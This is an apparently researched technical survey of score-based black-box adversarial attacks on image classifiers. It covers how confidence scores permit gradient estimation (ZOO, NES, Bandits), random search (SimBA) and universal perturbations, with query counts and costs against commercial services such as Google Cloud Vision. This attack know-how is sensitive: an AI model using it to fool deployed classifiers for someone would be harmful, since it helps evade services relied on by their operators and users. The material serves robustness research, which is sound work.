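# Black-box adversarial attacks from confidence scores, and whether they can produce universal perturbations

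## What does an attacker who sees only confidence scores have to work with?

A score-based black-box attack makes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, give a wrong answer without access to the model's weights. The attacker sends inputs to the classifier and reads the confidence score it returns for each class. Each input and the output returned for it make up one query. The attacker uses the scores to find a perturbation, a small change to the input that changes the classifier's answer.

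Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed perturbation can change a classifier's answer on most images, but its method used the model's internals. Whether an attacker can find such a perturbation from scores alone is a harder question, and the answer depends first on what the scores contain.

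An image reaches the classifier as a list of pixel values. Inception-v3, a common test model, takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. For each class $k$ the network computes a number $z_k$, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidence scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the label.

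Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 (cat), 2 (dog) and 1 (fox). The confidence scores are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the label is "cat". A slight change to the pixels moves the logits to 3.5, 2.2 and 1, and the scores to 0.738, 0.201 and 0.061. The label is still "cat", so an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the change helped, but one who sees only labels cannot. A further change in the same direction gives logits of 2.8, 3 and 1, scores of 0.419, 0.512 and 0.069, and the label "dog".

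Softmax scores hold nearly all the information in the logits. The logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference between the two logits, because the denominators cancel, so an attacker with exact scores can recover every logit up to a constant added to all of them. The scores don't include the gradient, the list of 268,203 slopes showing how the output responds to each pixel value, because each query gives the output at only one point.

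### Perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but gets a different answer. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, state the usual formal version: the altered input must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, and the classifier must give it a different label. The distance $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation $\delta$, and two norms dominate the literature:

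$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The scale used for these measurements also varies. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing classifiers, divides every difference by the allowed pixel range, so a change of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 becomes 0.039.

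Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited perturbations to a size of 10 in the L-infinity norm and 2,000 in the L2 norm. The average image in their test set measured about 250 and 50,000 in those norms, so both limits are about 4% of the average image's norm. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) uses the same kind of ratio, with limits of 4% for skin photographs and chest X-rays and 8% for retinal scans.

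L-infinity and L2 budgets allow different changes even when their percentages are equal. On an Inception-v3 input, an L-infinity budget of 10 lets all 268,203 values change by 10, which gives an L2 length of about 5,200. An L2 budget of 2,000 rules that out but lets 61 values change by the full range from 0 to 255. Neither norm closely matches what people perceive as similar, and Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that no distance measure does so perfectly.

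### Four kinds of access

The US standards institute NIST (2025) groups attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows and can do. For attacks on a trained classifier, four cases matter here.

| Access | What the attacker has | What a trial perturbation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's weights and gradients | The exact slope of the loss for every pixel value |
| Score-based | Queries to the target | Confidence scores |
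| Label-only | Queries to the target | The predicted class |
| Transfer | A substitute model | Everything about the substitute, nothing about the target |

NIST calls label-only attacks "decision-based"; other papers use "hard-label". NIST's definition of white-box access is also broader than the table's because it includes the training data and the architecture.

Transfer attacks and query attacks overlap in practice. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer attacks as having no interaction with the target, but NIST's examples include substitutes trained on the target's responses to queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, calls attacks that combine a substitute with queries "hybrid".

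Suya and colleagues distinguish two kinds of score-based access, the complete vector, with a score for every class, and top-$k$ feedback, with scores for only the $k$ highest classes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) treats the complete vector as the standard black-box setting and top-$k$ scores, bare labels and a cap on queries as further restrictions. Even top-1 feedback gives the attacker more than a label, because the attacker can see when the leading score falls.

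### Losses that scores are enough to compute

A search needs a single number to push up or down. The usual choice is the loss from training. For a classifier this is the cross-entropy between the scores and the truth, where the truth $q$ is a list with 1 for the true class $y$ and 0 everywhere else:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\log p_y$$

Only the true class's term in the loss is nonzero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of that class's score. An attacker who can read the score can therefore compute the loss without access to the weights. In the cat example, the loss rises from 0.170 to 0.304 to 0.870 (using natural logarithms) as the perturbation grows. An attacker who doesn't know the true label can use the model's own label for the clean image instead, as Koga and Takemoto do, which takes one query per image.

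An attacker who measures progress by cross-entropy loss cannot tell from the loss alone whether the label has changed. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the true class can still rank first with a score of 0.30, which gives a loss of 1.20. With only two classes, the attack has already succeeded if the true class scores 0.49, even though the loss is just 0.71.

The margin loss removes the ambiguity by comparing the true class with its closest rival:

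$$L_{\text{margin}} = p_y - \max_{j\neq y} p_j$$

The margin is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive while the model predicts the original class and negative once another class scores higher, so the attacker tries to lower it. For the three versions of the cat photograph, the margin is 0.730, 0.537 and −0.093. A targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong class $t$, lowers $\max_{j\neq t} p_j - p_t$ instead.

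*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the same margin with the logarithms of the scores. It adapts a white-box loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares logits, replacing each logit, which a black-box attacker cannot read, with a log score. For a softmax classifier, this leaves the loss unchanged because the difference between two log scores equals the difference between their logits.

The logarithm matters because trained networks often put nearly all the score on one class. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits shrinks from 12 to 10. The leading score falls from 0.999994 to 0.999955, a change that is easy to lose in rounding, while the difference between the log scores falls by 2. Chen and colleagues also set a minimum value for their loss, so that it stops falling once the new class leads by a set amount.

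### What prediction services return

Commercial services rarely return a complete softmax vector. Suya and colleagues consider top-k feedback the most likely case for deployed classifiers, but they found only one published attack designed for it.

According to its August 2026 documentation, AWS's ready-made image-labelling service, *DetectLabels*, returns label names, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. By default it leaves out every label below 55, but the caller can change that cut-off and can receive up to 1,000 labels. In the documentation's example, a picture of a tulip gets "flower", "plant" and "tulip", all at 99.0562. For models that customers train themselves, AWS's *DetectCustomLabels* (documentation as of June 2026) offers more, because a cut-off of 0 makes it return every label.

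Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, each with a score from 0 to 1. The scores do not sum to one, as Ilyas and colleagues noted in 2018. In January 2026, Google Cloud's documentation showed a street scene with the labels Street (0.873), Snapshot (0.852), Town (0.848), Night (0.804) and Alley (0.713), whose scores add up to 4.09.

These scores still give graded feedback, and an attacker can try to lower any one of them. But unlike softmax scores, they don't sum to a fixed total, so the score for "Street" can fall without any wrong label's score rising, and the simple relation between log scores and logits no longer holds. Once a label's score drops below the cut-off, which is 55 by default on AWS, the label disappears from the response and the attacker knows only that its score is below the cut-off. With three labels tied at 99.0562, there is no single predicted class to change, so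 the attacker has to decide whether success means removing a label, adding one or reordering the list.

Services can also limit queries and charge for them. AWS lists errors for callers who exceed their request limits. Ilyas and colleagues reported that the image service Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400.

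### One image or many

With a loss $L$ that rises as the attack improves (cross-entropy, or the margin with its sign reversed), the attacker's two possible goals look alike on paper:

$$\text{One image:}\quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

$$\text{Many images:}\quad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

The first search produces an input-dependent perturbation. It optimizes $\delta$ using only the scores of one image $x$, so each new image requires a new search. The second search uses the same $\delta$ in all $m$ terms. If the resulting perturbation also works on images outside the $m$, the attacker can add it to a new image without another search.

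An attacker who sees only scores needs one query to evaluate the first objective and $m$ queries to evaluate the second, one for each image in the set. With 1,000 images, testing a single candidate takes 1,000 queries.

The average loss is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation as one whose norm stays within the budget and which changes the label of at least a chosen share of images. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. An image whose true class has a score of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total loss, about as much as twenty images with a score of 0.5, some of which may still have their original label. A search can therefore raise the average by further lowering the true-class scores of a few images that are already misclassified, without changing any more labels.

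Koga and Takemoto avoid this by summing the plain scores and accepting a change when the sum falls, so no image can contribute more than 1. Zheng and colleagues give a margin loss for single images that stops at zero. It would have a similar effect in a sum over many images, because an image would add nothing to the sum once its label changed.

### Measures of success

Papers report an attack's outcome in several ways, so the same perturbation can produce quite different figures. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 test images, and an attacker adds the same perturbation to all 100. The predicted label changes on 40 of the 80 images that were classified correctly and on five of the 20 that were misclassified. Two of those five change to the true class.

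| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | Labels that differ from the model's own clean labels | 45 of 100, or 45% |
| Error against the true label | Labels that differ from the truth | 58 of 100, or 58% |
| Success on correctly classified images | Labels that change among the 80 the model had right | 40 of 80, or 50% |

The error figure is the highest, but it includes 20 points of error that were there before the attack. Papers on universal attacks usually report a fooling rate, as both Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Koga and Takemoto do. The black-box attacks in the survey by Suya and colleagues, most of them per-image, start from correctly classified images, so their success rates aren't comparable with fooling rates without adjustment.

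A fooling rate can also have a ceiling well below 100%. Half of Koga and Takemoto's chest X-rays were normal and half showed pneumonia, and their perturbations made the classifier label most images "pneumonia". The images already in that class kept their label, so the rate levelled off near 50%, even though the classifier could barely tell the two classes apart.

Targeted success is the share of images that end up in the chosen class, including any that would be classified that way without an attack. This baseline is negligible in the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who picked a random target for each image from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but not when classes are few or unbalanced. Koga and Takemoto report that without any attack, about 10% of their skin images already counted as melanoma and about 65% as naevus (an ordinary mole). The baseline was about 25% for a class of retinal scan and 50%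 for a class of chest X-ray. Their universal perturbation aimed at naevus reached 63.8% on Inception-v3, slightly less than the 64.8% reached by random noise of the same size.

Any claim of universality therefore needs both a comparison with random noise of equal norm and a test on held-out images that weren't used to build the perturbation. The held-out test matters because a search over $m$ images can fit quirks of those images that others don't share.

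## How can confidence scores replace gradients?

An attacker with a model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss and change every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. An attacker with only confidence scores can estimate that gradient by making small changes to the image and comparing the losses. This is a form of zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

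The simplest estimate covers one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises the value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, queries both images and divides the difference in loss by the distance between them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. If the loss is 1.203 after an increase of 0.01 and 1.199 after a decrease of 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.004 divided by 0.02, or 0.2.

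The attacker could instead compare each raised image with the original, whose loss takes only one query in total. That nearly halves the number of queries, but any curvature in the loss then adds an error proportional to $h$ to the estimated slope. In the symmetric version, the curvature adds the same amount to both losses and cancels, which leaves an error proportional to $h^2$.

The main difficulty is the number of queries. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 pixel values, so estimating a full gradient takes 536,406 queries by the symmetric method and 268,204 by the one-sided method. At the Clarifai price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, the symmetric estimate would cost about $1,280 for a single step, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

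### ZOO: a few coordinates at a time

Chen and colleagues designed ZOO in 2017 so that the attacker can move before paying for a full gradient. It uses the objective of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which trades the size of the perturbation against its effect:

$$\min_x\; \lVert x-x_0\rVert_2^2 + c\,f(x)$$

The original image is $x_0$, $f$ is the margin between log scores, and $c$ is the margin's weight. In each round the attacker picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates each slope with two queries and changes only those coordinates. Adam, a standard update rule, sets the size of each change using running averages of past slopes and of their squares. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and needs only one extra query per round, but Adam was faster.

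On large images, the attacker also searches a smaller space of possible perturbations. The attacker chooses 3,072 numbers instead of 268,203, arranged as a 32 by 32 grid in three colours, and smoothly enlarges the grid to 299 by 299 pixels. Each number then changes a whole patch of neighbouring pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on 150 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly. The attack, which was untargeted and had no fixed perturbation budget, succeeded on 88.9% of the images, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.37. A full ZOO run had 1,500 rounds and estimated 192,000 slopes, using 384,000 queries. That is fewer slopes than the image has pixel values, but enough to estimate the slope for each of the 3,072 grid numbers about 62 times.

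The small grid doesn't always contain a perturbation that works. Chen and colleagues took a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the model classify it as a "grand piano". The model initially gave "bagel" a score of 97.0% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. They enlarged the grid in stages to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, and sampled more often from regions where the pixels had already changed most. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. When they used the largest grid from the start, it did not succeed within the limit of 20,000 rounds.

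Chen and colleagues set the step size $h$ to 0.0001, about a fortieth of the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The attack works on a model that accepts unrounded pixel values, but if a service accepts only 8-bit files, the two images the attack compares would be identical after rounding.

### NES: random directions

The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing all the pixels at once. Let $u$ be a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Comparing the losses at $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$ gives the slope of the loss along $u$, and multiplying that slope by $u$ gives a crude estimate of the whole gradient. For small $\sigma$, the estimate is right on average. In its $i$-th coordinate, the slope along coordinate $i$ is multiplied by $u_i^2$, which averages 1, and the slope along each other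 coordinate $j$ is multiplied by $u_iu_j$, which averages 0.

Ilyas and colleagues built their 2018 attack on this idea, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). With $n$ opposite pairs, the estimate is:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

As a small example, suppose an image has two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 0.5, and the loss is $a^2+3b$. At these values, the loss is 1.75 and its true gradient is (1, 3), though the attacker can't see the formula. Let $\sigma$ be 0.1.

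1. The first random direction is (1.2, 0.4). The attacker queries (0.62, 0.54) and (0.38, 0.46) and computes losses of 2.0044 and 1.5244. The difference, 0.48, divided by 0.2 gives a slope of 2.4. Multiplying the direction by 2.4 gives (2.88, 0.96).
2. The second direction is (0.3, −0.8). The losses are 1.5409 and 1.9609, so the slope is −2.1 and the product is (−0.63, 1.68).
3. The average of the two products is (1.125, 1.32).

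The first product alone points 53 degrees away from the true gradient, and the second has the wrong sign for $a$. Their average is 22 degrees off and has the correct sign for both variables. A one-sided comparison along the first direction would give a slope of 2.544 instead of 2.4, because of the curvature in $a^2$.

With two pixel values there is no saving, since four queries would also give the exact gradient one coordinate at a time. The saving comes with large images, where the attacker can stop after a few dozen directions and take a step. In the NES attack each step uses only the signs of the estimate:

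$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_t)\big)$$

Each step raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount $\eta$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of its original. In the example, a step of 0.01 would move the image to (0.51, 0.51) and raise the loss from 1.75 to 1.79.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet test images, each with a randomly chosen target class, an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05 and a cap of one million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Each gradient estimate took 50 or 100 queries (the sample count is defined differently in the paper's text and its pseudocode).

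The NES attack reportedly needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but the experiments don't allow a fair comparison with ZOO. ZOO keeps shrinking the perturbation after it first succeeds, while the NES attack stops. The NES attack's L-infinity limit of 0.05 also allows an L2 length of up to 25.9 on an image of this size, more than twenty times the average length of ZOO's perturbations.

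### Why larger images need more queries

An estimate from $k$ random directions can contain only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. In $d$ dimensions, that part accounts on average for a fraction $k/d$ of the gradient's squared length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

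With 25 pairs of queries on an Inception-v3 input, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.01. Raising it to 0.1 takes about 2,700 pairs, and raising it to 0.5 takes about 67,000. On a 28 by 28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixel values, 25 pairs give a cosine of 0.18. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of pixel values.

Steps with a cosine of only 0.01 can still make progress together, because the errors of successive estimates point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the small correct parts add up. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the median NES attack of 11,550 queries would be equivalent to a single estimate from 5,775 pairs, with a cosine of about 0.15.

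Even such a rough estimate can be enough to change a classification. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) computed the true gradients for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and picked the other signs at random. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, compared with 50% for guessing. One step of size 0.05 along these signs changed the classification of more than 60% of the images. Estimating the gradient accurately takes many queries because each image has 268,203 pixel values, but a rough estimate is useful for the same reason, since the effect of the step is a sum over all of these values and a slight majority of correct signs can add up to a large change in the loss.

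### Smoothing width: bias against noise

The attacker also has to choose $\sigma$, the smoothing width. Queries at random points around an image give the attacker an average of the loss over that neighbourhood, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes as a Gaussian-smoothed version of the loss. The gradient estimate is right on average for the smoothed loss, but the gradient of the real loss can be different. This difference, called the bias, grows as $\sigma$ increases.

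A narrow neighbourhood has the opposite problem. The losses at nearby points are almost equal, so any error in the scores can swamp the difference between them. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease*, proved limits on both errors for a one-sided estimator that uses $K$ random directions of length 1 and a width $\mu$:

$$\text{bias}\le \mu\,\Lambda\sqrt d \qquad\qquad \text{variance per coordinate}\le \frac{8(s^2+C^2)\,d}{K\mu^2}$$

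Here $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the slopes change, $C$ is the largest possible loss and $s^2$ is the variance of any randomness in the returned values. Doubling the width doubles the bound on the bias and cuts the bound on the variance to a quarter. Doubling the number of directions halves the bound on the variance but leaves the bias unchanged.

The variance limit is a worst case. If the scores are exact and the loss is smooth, the difference in loss shrinks along with the width $\sigma$, and the noise levels off instead of growing without limit. If the scores are rounded, the error in the slope can keep growing as $\sigma$ shrinks. Suppose the attacker uses a score directly as the loss and the service rounds it to four decimal places. Each score can then be off by up to 0.00005. With $\sigma$ at 0.001, the value Ilyas and colleagues used for NES, a symmetric slope can be off by up to 0.05.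 Raising $\sigma$ to 0.01 reduces the largest rounding error to 0.005, but the attacker then averages over a neighbourhood ten times as wide.

### Bandits: using what the attacker can guess

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES has little room for improvement if the attacker starts with no information about the gradient. Each pair of queries gives one linear equation about the gradient, so $k$ pairs give $k$ equations in $d$ unknowns. The standard solution is least squares, which picks the shortest gradient that fits all the equations. Ilyas and colleagues showed that least squares is optimal in this setting and that NES gives almost the same answer when $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

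But an attacker has some information about the gradient. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so one number can stand for a whole square tile. With tiles of 10 by 10 pixels, for example, the number of unknowns for an Inception-v3 input falls from 268,203 to about 2,700. Gradients are also similar from one step to the next. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the average cosine between gradients at successive steps of an NES attack was about 0.9. NES doesn't use this similarity, because it starts each estimate from scratch.

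The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player chooses an action, learns only the loss from that action and has to choose again. In each round the attacker moves the image a short step along $v$, draws a random direction $u$, makes two queries and corrects $v$:

$$v \leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L\big(x+h(v+\tau u)\big)-L\big(x+h(v-\tau u)\big)}{h\tau}\,u$$

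The constants $h$ and $\tau$ set the distances at which the attacker queries, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Since $v$ appears in both queries, the difference between their results measures the slope along $u$, as in NES. The method improves on NES by adding that measurement to the earlier ones. If the attacker uses tiles, $v$ and $u$ have one entry per tile, and the attacker enlarges them to full size before each query. For L-infinity budgets, the attacker moves the image along the signs of $v$ and uses a different update that keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1.

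Ilyas and colleagues compared the attack with NES on 10,000 ImageNet images. They ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a cap of 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Norm | Success rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images NES also solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | L-infinity | 77.8% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, earlier steps only | L-infinity | 88.4% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
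| Bandits, earlier steps and tiles | L-infinity | 95.4% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | L2 | 65.6% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, earlier steps only | L2 | 69.6% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, earlier steps and tiles | L2 | 84.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

The last column is the fairest comparison of query counts. An attack that also succeeds on difficult images has a higher average because those images take more queries. This is why Bandits without tiles has a slightly higher average than NES in the L-infinity test, even though it needed 30% fewer queries on the images both attacks solved. Tiles made the larger difference to the number of queries under both norms.

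The attacker carries the running estimate $v$ from step to step within an image and resets it to zero for each new image.

### Newer estimators and their small tests

Work from 2025 reduces the noise further by making better use of queries the attacker has already paid for. R-AdaZO, the method of Shu and colleagues, changes one line of an Adam-style attack. Such attacks keep a running average $m$ of the gradient estimates and divide it by the square root of a second average, $w$, which tracks the squared size of the slopes:

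$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\hat g_t \qquad\qquad w_t=\beta_2w_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,m_t^2$$

An older method, ZO-AdaMM, uses $\hat g_t^2$ in the second formula where R-AdaZO uses $m_t^2$. Squaring a noisy estimate turns the noise into a large positive number, so $w$ grows and the steps become needlessly short.

Suppose the true slope is 0.1 and each estimate has independent noise with variance 1. The squared estimate averages 1.01. A running average with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ reduces the noise variance to 1/19, and the square of that running average has a mean of about 0.063. Dividing by the square root of 0.063 instead of that of 1.01 makes the step about four times as long.

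Shu and colleagues tested the method on one image from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Over five runs, ZO-AdaMM took an average of 15,500 iterations to change the label and R-AdaZO took 2,900.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, borrowed two ideas from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and reward. They proved that the usual one-sided Gaussian estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement-learning method, if REINFORCE subtracts the loss of the unchanged image from each result. Their own method, ZoAR, subtracts the average of recent losses instead:

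$$\hat g_t=\frac{1}{|H_t|-1}\sum_{(u,\,y)\in H_t}\frac{y-b_t}{\mu}\,u$$

The buffer $H_t$ holds the directions $u$ and losses $y$ from the last several rounds, and $b_t$ is the average of those losses. Reusing old queries makes the estimate less noisy without extra queries. It also adds bias, because the old losses were measured on earlier versions of the image, and this bias grows with buffer length and step size.

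Qiu and colleagues attacked a small network trained on MNIST and counted the iterations until the attack succeeded, again averaged over five runs.

| Update rule | Standard estimator | Averaged losses only | Averaged losses and reused queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 3,260 | 1,100 |
| R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 1,240 | 856 |

The two improvements overlap because R-AdaZO already averages away much of the noise. Reducing the noise helped ZO-AdaMM by a factor of 5.9, but R-AdaZO by a factor of only 2.7.

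These are gains in speed on an easy problem. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, about 1/342 as many as an Inception-v3 input, and estimating the full gradient with symmetric differences takes only 1,568 queries. In 2017, Chen and colleagues' ZOO had already changed the label of every MNIST image in its untargeted test. The newer results are also reported in iterations, each of which can contain many queries, so they can't be compared with the query counts for NES and Bandits.

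The absolute iteration counts also differ between experiments. ZO-AdaMM took 15,500 iterations in Shu and colleagues' test but 6,530 in Qiu and colleagues', even though the second test followed the same set-up as the first. The ratios within each experiment are more informative, but neither attack experiment shows whether they hold for photographs of ordinary size.

Research on single-image attacks for such photographs has largely moved away from gradient estimates. Javeri and colleagues describe a shift towards random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the loss improves. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks can now succeed with only dozens of queries.

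## How do attacks search without estimating a gradient?

In a random search, the attacker only needs to know which of two images has the better score, not how steeply the loss rises. Estimating a gradient may take dozens of queries before a single step, while a random search can make progress with every query. The number of queries a random search needs depends mostly on which changes the attacker tries.

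### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a random search called SimBA that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker chooses a step size $\eta$ and an orthonormal set of directions, which means that each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Starting from a perturbation $\delta$ of zero, the attacker repeats these steps until the label changes:

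1. Draw a direction $q$ at random from those not yet used.
2. Query $x+\delta+\eta q$, and keep the change if the true class's score falls.
3. Otherwise query $x+\delta-\eta q$, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither change helps, discard the direction.

Suppose the true class starts with a score of 0.700. Adding the first direction lowers the score to 0.690, so the attacker keeps the change. Adding the second direction raises the score to 0.694, but subtracting it lowers the score to 0.675, so the attacker keeps the subtraction. The third direction gives 0.678 when added and 0.676 when subtracted, both above 0.675, so the attacker discards it. Each addition or subtraction takes one query to test, so the attacker has used five queries to make two updates.

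If adding a direction works half the time, the attacker needs 1.5 queries per direction on average. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the data and the model. In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps changes that raise the target class's score. The same rule works on a sum of scores over many images, as in Koga and Takemoto's universal attack. Every decision compares two scores, so a defender can interfere by randomly disturbing the scores, as Dashtbani and colleagues do.

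The orthonormal directions also limit the size of the perturbation. After $T$ steps it is a sum of the directions, each multiplied by a number $\alpha_t$ equal to $\eta$, $-\eta$ or, for a discarded direction, 0. When the sum is squared, every product of two different directions is zero because they are at right angles:

$$\lVert\delta_T\rVert_2^2=\Big\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t q_t\Big\rVert_2^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T\eta^2$$

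After $T$ updates with step size $\eta$, the L2 norm of the perturbation is therefore at most $\eta\sqrt T$. With a step size of 0.2, 500 updates give a norm of at most 4.47. If the attacker could draw the same direction every time, the norm could reach 100.

The bound also means that an L2 perturbation budget of 5 has room for 625 updates of size 0.2, or 2,500 of size 0.1. Larger steps use up the budget sooner but may need fewer queries.

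### Smooth patterns instead of single pixels

The simplest orthonormal set has one direction for each colour value of each pixel. A step of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes one of these values by 51 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. The finished perturbation consists of sharp, scattered dots.

Guo and colleagues also tried the patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to store images. For an image of $d$ by $d$ pixels, with rows $i$ and columns $j$ numbered from 0, the pattern with frequencies $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

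$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi(2i+1)a}{2d}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi(2j+1)b}{2d}\Big)$$

These patterns are also orthonormal when scaled to length 1, so the norm bound still holds. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image. The attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 of them each time the current set runs out.

On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, adding or subtracting a low-frequency pattern lowered the true class's score for 98% of the patterns tried. Doing the same to a single pixel value lowered it for 73% of the values tried. The score also fell more steeply along the low-frequency patterns. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, which is also why tiles are useful in the Bandits attack.

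However, smooth patterns are more vulnerable to rounding. A step of 0.2 spread over one colour channel of a 224 by 224 image changes each value by only about a quarter of an 8-bit level, so an attacker whose target accepts only 8-bit files would have to take larger steps.

Guo and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They allowed 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted attacks, and chose each target class at random.

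| Directions | Goal | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Untargeted | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Low-frequency cosines | Untargeted | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Pixels | Targeted | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Low-frequency cosines | Targeted | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

For targeted attacks, the cosine version has a lower median query count but a higher mean, because on a few images it takes a very large number of queries or fails. The low frequencies may not contain a perturbation that works for those images. ZOO's small grid has the same weakness.

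SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns only its top labels. Guo and colleagues therefore tried to remove an image's three highest-ranked labels by lowering the largest of their scores. On 50 images, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the quoted price. A label-only attack succeeded 25% of the time with the same number of queries. In one example, SimBA changed the labels on a picture of camera equipment from "camera accessory" at 87% to "weapon" and "gun", both at 94%, although "gun" had already been among the original labels at 61%.

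### Searching the corners of the budget

SimBA moves toward the limit of its perturbation budget in small steps. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, an attacker can instead start with a perturbation of the maximum size.

If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the best perturbation would raise each value by $\varepsilon$ where the slope is positive and lower it by $\varepsilon$ where the slope is negative. The attacker would only have to choose a sign for each value. The allowed perturbations form a high-dimensional cube, and each choice of signs is one of its corners.

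Strong perturbations still tend to lie near corners even though real networks are not linear. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples made with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and found that about 70% of the changes were at the maximum or minimum allowed.

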